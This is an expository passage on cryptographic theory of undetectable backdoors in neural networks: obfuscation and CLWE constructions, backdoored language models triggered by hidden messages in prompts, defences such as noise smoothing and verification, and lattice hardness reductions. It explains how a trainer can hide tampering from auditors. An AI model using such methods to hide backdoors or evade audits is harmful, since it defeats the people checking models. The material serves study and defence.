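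The backdoored circuit contains the output of a pseudorandom generator, and the seed is part of the key. The third circuit contains a truly random string instead. If the seed has 100 bits and the string has 200, the generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the probability that it can produce a given random string is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If it can't, no key opens the backdoor, and the third circuit computes the same function as the honest one, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. The third circuit and the backdoored one differ only in whether the string is random or pseudorandom, and the generator hides that difference. An auditor's advantage in distinguishing the honest model from the backdoored one is at most the sum of its advantages in these two comparisons, and both are negligible.

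Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, where the trigger is a secret message hidden in an innocent-looking prompt. To do this, they assume there is a function that can hide messages in text and recover them, but they do not construct one.

### How far the honest models are from real ones

The worst-case objection fails for all four theorems, but each white-box proof covers only the distribution of honest models chosen for that theorem. This restriction is more than a convenience, because a white-box backdoor has to be concealed in the randomness of honest models, and the proof has to show that the tampered randomness looks like honest randomness. If honest training always returned one particular network that the auditor knew, the auditor could compare the weights and notice any change. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore think white-box undetectability is unlikely to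 be possible for arbitrary training procedures.

For random Fourier features, the honest distribution of the hidden weights is easy to describe, because they are drawn from a Gaussian and training doesn't change them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. The reduction would also be harder to carry out. The cryptographer in the proof could build an honest or a backdoored network from her vectors because the proof concerned only the hidden weights. In a modern network, training adjusts every layer many times, which may erase a pattern in the starting weights.

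Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that with many layers it becomes "way, way, way more annoying to actually prove stuff". Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights can survive gradient descent, the usual training method.

The obfuscation theorem avoids this difficulty, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use. An auditor who expected an ordinary trained network would immediately be suspicious of an obfuscated one, whether or not it had a backdoor.

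Goldwasser and colleagues had already made the same complaint about an earlier construction by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon, whose malicious model was an obfuscated program that no natural training algorithm would produce. They had also considered using obfuscation themselves but judged its guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability. The 2024 result gets around this by obfuscating the honest models too. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a client who refuses obfuscated models.

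Some newer work aims at more realistic networks. Bogdanov and colleagues mention one result that uses sparse PCA to make backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers computationally undetectable. They also mention a method whose backdoors survived several defences, which is much weaker evidence than a proof of computational undetectability because a new defence may succeed.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in transformer language models that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even after reading the weights. This makes the search question hard for a modern architecture. But the backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor who reads the weights may still be able to see the tampering.

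### Does the key give the trainer any power?

Undetectable tampering matters less if honest models already have the weakness it introduces. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with "backdoor strength", which compares the adversarial examples available with the key to the best an efficient attacker can find without it. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. They report that the CLWE construction has a strength below 1, so an efficient attacker without the key can find better adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

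The sizes in the theorem make this easy to believe. For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the theorem allows a backdoor that changes at most 100 of them and moves the input a distance of 20. Each cosine unit in these networks completes a full cycle each time the weighted sum of its inputs rises by 1. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes that sum by about 1, enough to leave the unit at an unrelated point in its cycle. A step one twentieth as long as the backdoor's therefore scrambles the hidden layer, and an attacker who tries several such steps has a good chance of reversing the network's answer.

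Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs a far smaller change to the input than natural adversarial examples do. They put the change natural examples need at about √d for inputs with d coordinates, based on theorems showing that a random input very likely lies within roughly √d of the decision boundary of any non-trivial classifier. This is an upper limit on the distance, so much smaller changes can be enough to alter a particular classifier's output.

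The undetectability theorem implies that honest networks share this fragility. Anyone can check whether two inputs are close together and whether the network gives them different answers. Suppose an efficient search found such a pair in 90% of backdoored networks but only 50% of honest ones. Running the search would then detect backdoors with an advantage of 0.4, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient attack that doesn't use the key therefore works on honest networks almost as often as on backdoored ones.

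It is therefore hard to tell whether these networks were tampered with, but an auditor who wants to know whether bad inputs exist can find some, whoever trained the model. Anyone who sees one backdoored input next to the original can also work out the key and use it to alter every other input.

The relu construction has a similar problem. Tripling an input triples the output of every relu unit, so the average output rises from about 0.40 to about 1.20, above the threshold of 1 that the proof uses as a reasonable upper limit. Tripling moves an input of length 1 by a distance of 2, and the backdoor has to move it by more than 1. A loan applicant who could make changes that large would have little need to buy a backdoor key.

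### Tampering with a model that was meant to be robust

The best reply to this criticism is that a client may have asked for a model without such weaknesses. If Goldwasser and colleagues' idealised robust training algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, without the client knowing.

When honest models are robust, the key gives the trainer power that others lack, because undetectability by itself guarantees that nobody can efficiently exploit the weakness without the key. Honest models have no adversarial examples for a search to find. If an efficient search found them in backdoored models more than a negligible fraction of the time, it would distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, which undetectability rules out.

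The reply does need an undetectable backdoor for the robust training algorithm in question. The signature theorem provides one for every training algorithm, including future ones, when auditors can only submit queries. The random Fourier feature theorem is little help when auditors can read the weights. It allows any method of fitting the output weights, including methods designed for robustness, but the networks remain fragile in their hidden layer.

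The obfuscation theorem gives a stronger result. Suppose a credit model's inputs and score all run from 0 to 1, and changing every input by up to 0.01 moves the honest model's score by at most 0.01, apart from rounding. In the honest model, an applicant with a score of 0.2 cannot reach 0.9 through such small changes. In the backdoored version, the key-holder can use changes of that size to bring the score within 0.01 of 0.9. No efficient auditor can tell the two versions apart, even with all the weights. This is a serious white-box threat, though the proof applies only to a bank that accepts obfuscated models.

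Successful verification limits the threat further. When a verifier proves that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer, it also rules out any backdoor that works by a change of that size to that input. If an efficient verifier could prove this for 80% of inputs to honestly trained models, it would easily detect a backdoor that works on every input with a change of that size, because it could never prove this for the backdoored model. Such a backdoor can therefore be white-box undetectable only where efficient verifiers almost always fail to prove that honest models are robust. It would be hard to hide one in the image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN settled 95% of cases, at least if it depended on changes as small as those in that benchmark.

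A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the difference between two inputs is much smaller than the typical size of the noise, their averages are nearly the same, even if a dishonest trainer built the model. If the correct answer also varies smoothly with the input, the averaged model is about as accurate as the original.

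But the client has to guess how large the trainer's changes might be. A trainer who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and too much noise makes the model useless. Further training is a less reliable remedy because most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent.

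## How does worst-case hardness of lattice problems become average-case hardness?

The random Fourier feature theorem relies on CLWE, whose random instances are hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Few hard problems have such a guarantee. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out that even if somebody proved that factoring is hard in the worst case, RSA users could not be sure that their own keys were hard to factor. They add that random instances of some NP-hard problems are easier than the worst ones.

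The guarantee comes from a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, a proof that any algorithm that succeeds on random instances of one problem could be used to solve every instance of another. The proof must show how to convert an arbitrary instance of the second problem into an instance of the first that looks random.

### A random disguise for discrete logarithms

The simplest disguise works for discrete logarithms. When the powers of 5 are divided by 23, the remainders are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8 and so on, running through every number from 1 to 22 before they repeat. The discrete logarithm of 8 is 6, because 8 is the sixth number in this sequence. When 23 is replaced by a suitable prime with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to find discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer.

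Suppose a solver finds base-5 logarithms modulo 23 for most numbers, and a mathematician wants the logarithm of 8, on which it may fail. She picks a random exponent, say 3, and multiplies 8 by 5³. Since 5³ is 10 modulo 23, the product is 80, which reduces to 11. The solver returns 9 as the logarithm of 11. Multiplying by 5³ added 3 to the logarithm, so she subtracts 3 and gets 6 as the logarithm of 8.

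Because she chose the exponent at random, the solver was equally likely to receive any of the 22 numbers, whichever number she started from. Its chance of success on the disguised 8 therefore equals its average success rate. A solver that is right on only 10% of numbers would be enough, because she can check each answer by raising 5 to that power and would need ten attempts on average.

This is a random self-reduction, because it turns an instance of a problem into a random instance of the same problem. It shows that all logarithms to a given modulus are about equally hard, though they may all be easy, as they are modulo 23. It can't compare the difficulty of one modulus with another. Lattice reductions achieve more, because they turn every lattice of a given dimension into random instances of one problem.

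Regev's *Lattice-based Cryptography* contrasts this with encryption based on factoring, where designers have to choose a distribution to draw their numbers from. They should obviously avoid even numbers, but there may be other bad choices that nobody has noticed. A worst-case guarantee removes this worry because the proof specifies the distribution.

### Short vectors in a lattice

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors b₁, …, bₙ that point in independent directions:

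L = { z₁b₁ + … + zₙbₙ : every zᵢ is a whole number }

A lattice has many bases, and a short vector in the lattice can be hard to see from a basis of long ones. For example, the basis vectors (7, 14) and (4, 9) have lengths of about 15.7 and 9.8. Twice the first minus three times the second is (2, 1), which has a length of about 2.2 and is the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice.

The approximate shortest-vector problem, γ-SVP, is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a factor of γ, given any basis. If γ is 10 and the true length is 2.2, an estimate of 20 is good enough. A related problem, SIVP, is to find n short lattice vectors in independent directions.

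A simple procedure finds the shortest vector in two dimensions, but Regev guesses that the problem is extremely difficult in several hundred. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász introduced in 1982, is efficient, but it only guarantees to approximate the shortest vector to within a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension n. Every known algorithm that guarantees a factor polynomial in n, such as n or n², takes exponential time.

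The size of the approximation factor greatly affects how hard the problem is in practice. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) cites simulations of the best practical algorithms suggesting that solving γ-SVP with γ = nᵏ takes roughly 2 to the power 0.29n/(2k + 1) steps. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 2⁹⁷ steps for a factor of n, but only 2⁵⁸ for a factor of n². A reduction from n-SVP therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than one from n²-SVP.

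### SIS, LWE and CLWE

The random problems at the other end of these reductions look much simpler than lattices. In the short integer solution problem (SIS), the solver receives m random vectors a₁, …, aₘ, each with n entries modulo q. It must find coefficients xᵢ, each −1, 0 or 1 and not all zero, such that

x₁a₁ + … + xₘaₘ = 0 (mod q)

With n = 1, q = 23 and the numbers 3, 7, 12, 15 and 19, one solution is −3 + 7 + 19 = 23. A solution must exist because the five numbers have 32 subsets but there are only 23 possible sums modulo 23. Two subsets must therefore have the same sum, and subtracting one from the other gives a solution. Without the limit on the coefficients, ordinary elimination would solve these linear equations easily.

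Learning with errors (LWE) hides a secret vector s, which has n entries modulo q. The solver receives many pairs (a, b), where a is a random vector and

b = ⟨s, a⟩ + e (mod q)

Here ⟨s, a⟩ is the inner product s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ, and e is a small random error. If q = 23, s = (5, 9), a = (4, 7) and e = 1, then b is 20 + 63 + 1 = 84, which is 15 modulo 23. The task is to recover s, or just to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which b is completely random.

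Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005. In the revised version of his paper, *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), he explains why the errors matter. Without them, Gaussian elimination would recover s from about n equations. But combining equations also combines their errors. When q = 2, the probability that a guess made by combining about n equations is right exceeds one half by only an exponentially small amount.

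LWE has a random self-reduction of its own. Adding ⟨t, a⟩ to b changes the secret from s to s + t without changing the error. With t = (1, 2) in the example above, b goes from 15 to 10, which fits the new secret (6, 11) with the same error of 1. Random shifts of this kind can therefore turn a solver that works for a noticeable fraction of secrets into one that works for all of them.

In the continuous version, CLWE, the vector y has n independent coordinates from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and the secret w is a direction (a vector of length 1). The solver receives pairs (y, z), where

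z = c⟨w, y⟩ + e (mod 1)

and must distinguish them from pairs in which z is uniformly random between 0 and 1. To get the Gaussian pancakes of the backdoor theorem, keep only the vectors y for which z is close to 0. These vectors lie near parallel planes at right angles to w, spaced 1/c apart. The main hardness theorem for CLWE requires c to be at least 2√n. In 10,000 dimensions, the pancakes are then at most 1/200 of a standard deviation apart.

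### From an arbitrary lattice to a random SIS instance

Miklós Ajtai found the first reduction of this type in 1996. The version most people now learn uses Gaussian noise, following a technique Regev (2003) introduced in *New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions*. This version depends on an effect called smoothing, in which enough noise makes a lattice's pattern disappear.

Smoothing is easiest to see in one dimension, with the whole numbers as the lattice. Suppose we draw a random point from a Gaussian centred on 0 and keep only its fractional part. If the standard deviation is 1/4, the fractional part is about 3.7 times as likely to be near 0 as near 1/2. The difference in likelihood shrinks to 3% at a standard deviation of 1/2, and to about one part in 100 million at a standard deviation of 1. The fractional part is then almost perfectly uniform, so it reveals almost nothing about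 where the lattice points are.

Every lattice has a noise level η at which this happens. Regev's survey gives the reduction with q = 2²ⁿ and m = 4n². The reduction starts with any basis of any lattice and uses a solver for random SIS instances as follows.

1. Run LLL on the basis, so that no basis vector is longer than 2ⁿη.
2. Draw m random points around the origin from a Gaussian with standard deviation η in each coordinate. (Nobody has told the algorithm what η is, but it can try a polynomial number of guesses.)
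3. Write each point as a combination of the basis vectors and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. Smoothing makes these nearly uniform.
4. Multiply the fractional parts by q and round them to whole numbers. The result is m nearly uniform vectors modulo q, which is a random SIS instance.
5. Give the instance to the solver. Combine the original Gaussian points using the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 that it returns, and round the total to a nearby lattice vector.

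A small example shows why the last step gives a short vector. It uses the lattice with basis (7, 14) and (4, 9) again, with q = 10. I chose the three points in this table so that no rounding is needed.

| Point | Coefficients in the basis | Fractional parts × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1.0, 1.2) | 0.6 and −0.8 | (6, 2) |
| B = (1.7, −0.2) | 2.3 and −3.6 | (3, 4) |
| C = (0.7, 0.0) | 0.9 and −1.4 | (9, 6) |

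The fractional part of a negative number is its distance from the nearest whole number below it, so −0.8 becomes 0.2. The solver receives only the last column. It finds that (6, 2) + (3, 4) − (9, 6) = (0, 0) and returns the coefficients 1, 1 and −1. Applying these coefficients to the original points gives A + B − C = (2, 1), the shortest vector in the lattice.

The total was a lattice vector because the fractional parts cancelled, leaving a whole-number combination of the basis vectors. It was fairly short because it was the sum of a few points near the origin. In the general case, the total is the sum of at most 4n² points, each about √n × η long, so its length is at most about 4n²·⁵η. Rounding moves the total by at most 4n³η/2ⁿ, which is negligible in high dimensions. Vectors within a polynomial factor of η are short enough to solve approximate SVP.

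The total might still be the zero vector, which would be useless. Suppose the third point had been (2.7, 1.0) instead of (0.7, 0.0). Its fractional parts are also 0.9 and 0.6, so the solver would have received the same instance and could have given the same answer, in which case the total would have been (0, 0). The solver has no information about which of the two points was drawn, so it can't select coefficients to make the total zero. Regev's survey sketches a proof that the total is nonzero with very high probability, even if the solver is designed to make the reduction fail.

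Ajtai's own proof used no Gaussians. As Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi describe it in *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems*, the proof builds a large, almost cubic box out of lattice vectors, cuts it into qⁿ small cells, and picks random lattice points inside it. The cells containing these points form the SIS instance. The solver's answer leads to a new lattice vector at most half as long as the longest in the current collection, and the process repeats until the vectors are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. In their version that factor is qn⁶, which is more than n¹¹ for the values of q the proof allows. Daniele Micciancio and Regev later reduced it to roughly n.

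As Ajtai notes in *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem*, one can also efficiently generate a random lattice together with a short vector in it. This matters for backdoors because whoever generates the lattice this way knows a solution that nobody else can efficiently find.

### What "based on worst-case hardness" means

Cryptographers describe SIS, LWE and CLWE as "based on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems". "Worst-case" describes the assumption about lattice problems, while the conclusion is about random instances of SIS, LWE and CLWE, so the phrase does not mean that only contrived instances are hard.

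The worst-case assumption requires only that every efficient algorithm for approximate SVP fail on some lattices, so it could still hold if an efficient algorithm solved the problem on 99.9% of them. But it would be false if an efficient algorithm solved just 0.1% of random SIS instances in every dimension, because the reduction could keep drawing new points until that algorithm succeeded, and so find short vectors in every lattice.

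Worst-case hardness is a weaker assumption than average-case hardness, so a theorem that assumes only worst-case hardness is stronger. In the verification theorems about ReLU networks, worst-case hardness is the conclusion rather than an assumption.

### Reductions to LWE and CLWE

Regev's reduction from lattice problems to LWE starts with many very long lattice vectors, which are easy to produce. In each round, it uses an LWE solver to turn them into the same number of lattice vectors less than half as long. After about 3n rounds, the vectors are short enough to solve approximate SVP and SIVP.

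Each round has two parts. The first takes a point near a companion lattice, called the dual, and uses the solver to find the dual lattice vector closest to that point. The coordinates of this vector, modulo q, serve as the secret s. Inner products between the point and the long vectors from the previous round give the noisy equations, and smoothing makes the equations' coefficients nearly uniform, as LWE requires.

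The second part uses this ability to find closest vectors to produce shorter lattice vectors, and Regev needed a quantum computer for it. On an ordinary computer, the obvious way to produce a point close to the lattice is to choose a lattice vector and move it slightly. The solver then returns the chosen vector, which was already known. A quantum computer can use the same answer to erase its record of the chosen vector without disturbing the rest of the calculation. This leaves a quantum state from which it can obtain a shorter lattice vector.

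An efficient LWE solver would therefore give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems, even if the solver ran on an ordinary computer. To conclude that LWE is hard, one has to assume that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers too. Regev believes they are, but he says the only evidence is that nobody has found a quantum algorithm for them that beats ordinary algorithms.

Chris Peikert removed the quantum step in 2009. His reduction shifts a lattice vector by a random displacement of a chosen size and checks whether the solver can recover the vector. If the lattice has a nonzero vector much shorter than the displacement, several lattice vectors are plausible starting points, and no solver can reliably choose the right one. Testing displacements of different sizes therefore gives an estimate of the length of the shortest nonzero vector. The reduction requires the modulus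 q to be exponentially large, unless one assumes that a less standard lattice problem is hard. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013), by Zvika Brakerski and colleagues, removed this restriction with the first non-quantum reduction from standard lattice problems to LWE with a polynomial modulus.

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced CLWE in 2021 and proved it hard with a quantum reduction from lattice problems. In 2022, Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a direct reduction from LWE to CLWE that needs no quantum computer. Their method is roughly smoothing in reverse. It divides an LWE vector a by q, so that its entries lie between 0 and 1, and adds a little noise to fill the gaps between the possible values. It then adds a random whole number to each entry, chosen so that the result follows a wide Gaussian. For example, 0.3 might become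 −1.7 or 2.3. Since s has whole-number entries, these additions change the inner product only by a whole number, which disappears modulo 1. Rescaling the vectors then gives CLWE samples.

In the table, Õ notation omits logarithmic factors. The factors for the first four reductions come from Aggarwal and colleagues, except for Ajtai's, which is a large power of n.

| Reduction | Random problem | Factor γ for the lattice problem | Quantum? |
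|---|---|---|---|
| Ajtai (1996) | SIS | Large power of n | No |
| Micciancio and Regev (2004) | SIS | Õ(n) | No |
| Regev (2005) | LWE, polynomial modulus | Õ(n¹·⁵) | Yes |
| Peikert (2009) | LWE, exponential modulus | Õ(n²) | No |
| Brakerski and colleagues (2013) | LWE, polynomial modulus | Polynomial, larger than Peikert's | No |
| Bruna and colleagues (2021) | CLWE | Polynomial | Yes |
| Gupte and colleagues (2022) | CLWE, by way of LWE | Polynomial, inherited from LWE | No |

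Regev's factor is Õ(n/α) when the errors have standard deviation αq. The Õ(n¹·⁵) in the table is for α slightly below 1/√n. Smaller errors make the LWE problem easier and the factor larger, so the theorem is weaker.

Because of the 2022 result, the hardness of CLWE and the random Fourier feature theorem that relies on it no longer have to depend on a quantum assumption, at least for suitable choices of c and the error size.

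Aggarwal and colleagues report that nobody had improved the factors for polynomial-time reductions to SIS and LWE in over a decade. They obtained better factors by allowing the reduction to take exponential time, 2^(εn) for any small constant ε. This lowers the factor to Õ(√n) for SIS and to Õ(n) for LWE, with or without a quantum computer. These results need the stronger assumption that lattice problems take exponential time, which cryptographers widely believe.

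### One distribution at a time

Each reduction proves hardness for one distribution, and a small change to that distribution can make the problem trivial. If the first two vectors in an SIS instance are always equal, then x = (1, −1, 0, …, 0) is a solution. If LWE has no errors, Gaussian elimination recovers the secret. The lattice problems are as hard as before in both cases, but the reduction does not produce instances from the changed distribution.

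For some parameters outside the proven range, nobody knows whether LWE is hard. Regev's theorem requires αq to be greater than 2√n, so it doesn't cover LWE with q = 2, a much older problem called learning parity with noise. The best algorithm he cites for that problem takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time, which is slightly faster than exponential. He suggests that the failure to prove hardness for small moduli could be a sign that the problem is easier than people believe.

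A new distribution usually requires a new reduction, such as the one Bruna and colleagues found for CLWE sixteen years after LWE. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a problem about random Gaussian matrices is hard under the same worst-case lattice assumption.

Hardness carries over to anything an efficient algorithm computes from a random instance. If no efficient auditor can distinguish Gaussian starting weights from striped ones, training both by the same efficient procedure won't make them distinguishable, although it may stop the stripes from working as a backdoor.

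### Why NP-hardness is not the starting point

Basing average-case hardness on P ≠ NP would be even better, because that is a weaker assumption than the hardness of approximate lattice problems. This would require a reduction that works with a factor γ for which γ-SVP is NP-hard. γ-SVP is NP-hard for every constant γ, at least under randomised reductions, but there is strong evidence that NP-hardness stops at or below √n. In 10,000 dimensions, √n is 100, while the polynomial-time reductions in the table need factors of at least about 10,000.

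The evidence comes from Dorit Aharonov and Regev, who showed that when γ is about √n, there are short proofs that a lattice has no short vector. A short vector is itself a short proof that one exists, so at this factor both answers have short proofs. If such a problem were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level. Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser had earlier found a similar obstacle to NP-hardness at the slightly smaller factor √(n/log n), using a proof in which the prover and verifier interact.

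Aharonov and Regev's proofs are easiest to describe for a related question, whether a point t is far from the lattice. The prover supplies many vectors w from the dual lattice, meaning vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. The verifier computes the average of cos(2π⟨w, t⟩). If t is a lattice vector, every cosine is 1. If t is only close to a lattice vector, the average is still high as long as the vectors w are not too long, which the verifier can check. A low average therefore proves that t is far from the lattice, and when t is far, an honest prover can choose vectors that make the average low. An efficient reduction converts shortest-vector questions into closest-vector questions without changing γ, so the result applies to both.

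A second obstacle applies to all NP-complete problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2006 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if there were a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to an average-case problem in NP. A reduction is non-adaptive if none of its questions to the solver depend on the solver's earlier answers.

The idea behind the proof comes from Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow. Suppose a reduction could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by asking 1,000 random questions, and that 30% of random questions have the answer "yes". A prover could then convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable by giving a short proof for each "yes" answer. The prover can't fake these proofs, and if it withheld many of them, the verifier would receive noticeably fewer than the expected 300. The verifier could therefore trust nearly all of the answers and run the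 reduction. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short proofs of a kind that most theorists think don't exist.

The argument assumes that the reduction treats the solver as a black box, using only its answers. In 2018, Shuichi Hirahara avoided this restriction with a reduction that also uses the fact that the solver is an efficient program. Ilango (2023) explains in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* that Hirahara's reduction applies to approximate versions of two problems. One is finding the size of the smallest circuit that computes a given function, and the other is finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. If either approximate version is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average.

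Nobody has proved that these problems are NP-complete. If the approximate versions that Hirahara's reduction handles were NP-complete, P ≠ NP would be close to implying average-case hardness for NP. Ilango proved that these problems are NP-hard in a model where every program and circuit can consult the same random function, including in cases to which Hirahara's reduction applies. This is encouraging evidence, but results in such models do not always hold in the real world. Even a complete proof would show hardness only for random strings or functions, and researchers would still have to connect that result to neural networks.

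### Problems with no worst-case backing

The backdoor theorem for random ReLU networks instead assumes that sparse PCA is hard. The main reason to believe this is a reduction from planted clique, which is itself an average-case problem.

An instance of planted clique is a graph on n points, made in one of two ways. In the first, a coin flip for each pair of points determines whether they are connected. The second starts the same way, then picks k of the points at random and connects every pair among them, forming a clique. The problem is to tell which way the graph was made. With a million points, a graph made the first way almost certainly has no clique larger than about 40, so an unlimited search would find a planted clique of 100. But the known efficient algorithms work only when k is at least around √n, which here is about 1,000.

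Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but this is no evidence that planted clique is hard. Nobody has found a way to turn an arbitrary graph into one that looks like a random graph with a planted clique, although Ajtai found a comparable method for lattices. The evidence that planted clique is hard is many years of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm, and proofs that particular families of algorithms fail.

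The consequences would therefore be very different if the assumptions behind the two white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues turned out to be false. Someone could find an efficient algorithm for planted clique without solving any worst-case problem that theorists believe is hard. That algorithm would remove the main argument that sparse PCA is hard, although sparse PCA might still be hard. An efficient algorithm for CLWE, by contrast, would approximate the shortest vector in every lattice and threaten the lattice-based encryption that governments are now adopting to defend against quantum computers.

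## Which audit questions are hard for networks with random weights?

A neural network normally starts training with random weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These networks are not contrived examples, and their distribution is known exactly, so theorists can prove more about them than about fully trained ones. How hard they are to audit depends heavily on the question. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient auditor can find two inputs that a certain kind of random network treats as almost identical. Under a different assumption, no efficient algorithm can reliably reconstruct small random networks from examples. But an auditor can quickly estimate the average output of a wide random network without running it.

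### Inputs that a random layer confuses

Suppose the first layer of a network takes four numbers as input and outputs one number, with weights 0.62, −1.31, 0.44 and 1.10. Raising any one of the four numbers by 1 changes the output by at least 0.44. But raising the first, second and fourth by 1 and lowering the third by 1 changes it by only 0.62 − 1.31 − 0.44 + 1.10 = −0.03. Two inputs that differ in this way form a collision, a pair of different inputs with nearly the same output.

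Larger layers have far closer collisions. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ ways to raise or lower every input by 1. If the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, each pattern typically changes an output by about √n. For small κ, the probability that it changes the output by less than κ√n is about 0.8κ. A pattern succeeds if it changes all m of the layer's outputs this little, so the expected number of successful patterns is about 2ⁿ × (0.8κ)ᵐ. This stays above 1 until κ falls to around 2^(−n/m). Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the actual number is usually close to this expected number, provided m is much smaller than n.

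In a layer that compresses a million pixel values into 1,000 numbers, a random pattern changes each output by about 1,000. The best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues cite, from work by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, finds a pattern that changes each output by at most about 32, the square root of the number of outputs. The best pattern that exists changes each output by about 10⁻²⁹⁸.

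Efficient algorithms can close almost none of that gap if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Under that assumption, for any fixed ε above 0, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding a pattern that changes every output by less than 1/m^ε. This holds even if the algorithm may change each input by any whole number up to some polynomial limit. Bogdanov and colleagues take this result from two 2025 papers, one by Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and one that they wrote with Vaikuntanathan.

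For a layer with a single output, the proof needs a stronger assumption, that lattice problems stay hard even for algorithms with somewhat less than exponential time. It also leaves a wider gap between what efficient algorithms are known to achieve and what is proven hard. With a million weights, the best pattern changes the output by roughly 2 to the power −1,000,000. Ignoring constants in the exponents, Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp's efficient 1982 algorithm reaches about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, while the hardness proof covers only changes of about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ or smaller. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can reach the values in between.

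The restriction to whole-number inputs makes the problem hard, as the limit on coefficients does in SIS. With arbitrary real inputs, linear algebra would quickly find an exact collision.

### From one layer to a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues extend this result to deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer is a Gaussian matrix with fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
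2. The later layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what they receive cannot cause a very large change in the final output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

They argue that each constraint is reasonable. Engineers already use random Gaussian matrices to compress data, because such matrices approximately preserve the distances between data points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Some engineers also limit how much a layer can stretch its input, to make the network more robust. Computers already store all data with limited precision.

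The second constraint still excludes most familiar networks. An ordinary relu unit can give the same output for inputs that the first layer kept apart, so the theorem requires a "leaky" relu, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, often 0.01, instead of turning them into 0. Every later layer must also have at least as many outputs as inputs, which rules out an ordinary classifier that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten scores.

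With these constraints, an auditor that finds collisions in the whole network also finds them in the first layer. As in the proof for random Fourier features, anyone can use a given Gaussian matrix as the first layer, train the rest as usual, and give the network to the auditor. If the auditor returns two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the first layer's outputs must also be nearly equal, because the later layers cannot bring distant points close together. Subtracting one input from the other gives a whole-number vector that the matrix sends close to zero. No efficient algorithm can find such a vector if lattice problems are hard.

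This is a trained-model claim for the search question. Almost every honest network in the class has very close collisions, and every efficient auditor almost always fails to find one, even when given all the weights. The trainer may use any data and any efficient method to train the later layers, as long as the result satisfies the second constraint. Few hardness theorems cover so much of an honest training procedure, but the hardness here comes entirely from the one untrained layer.

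### A backdoor that unlimited computing might miss

A dishonest trainer can arrange to know a collision that nobody else can find. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that every efficient training algorithm meeting the constraints has a dishonest version, which outputs a network together with a secret key. Given any input, someone with the key can find another input with almost the same output.

The total variation distance between honest and planted networks equals the advantage of the best possible auditor, even one with unlimited computing time. It is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The strength of the backdoor is how much closer the key-holder's collisions are than any that an efficient attacker could find. It is at least about 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances.

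The small distance also explains why almost all honest networks must contain close collisions. Every planted network has one. If only 80% of honest networks did, an auditor with unlimited time could try every pair of inputs in the allowed range and flag any network with a collision that close. It would flag all the planted networks and 80% of the honest ones, an advantage of 0.2. In the million-pixel example, the advantage can be at most about √(m/n), or 0.03, so roughly 97% or more of honest networks must have such a collision. Their trainers don't know where it is, and under the lattice assumption nobody can find it efficiently.

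An auditor can answer the existence question for these networks without looking at the weights, because nearly every such network has close collisions. The search question is computationally hard. The tampering question is nearly impossible to answer for a single network when m is much smaller than n, and more computing power would not help. With the earlier CLWE backdoor, by contrast, an auditor with unlimited time could find the secret direction.

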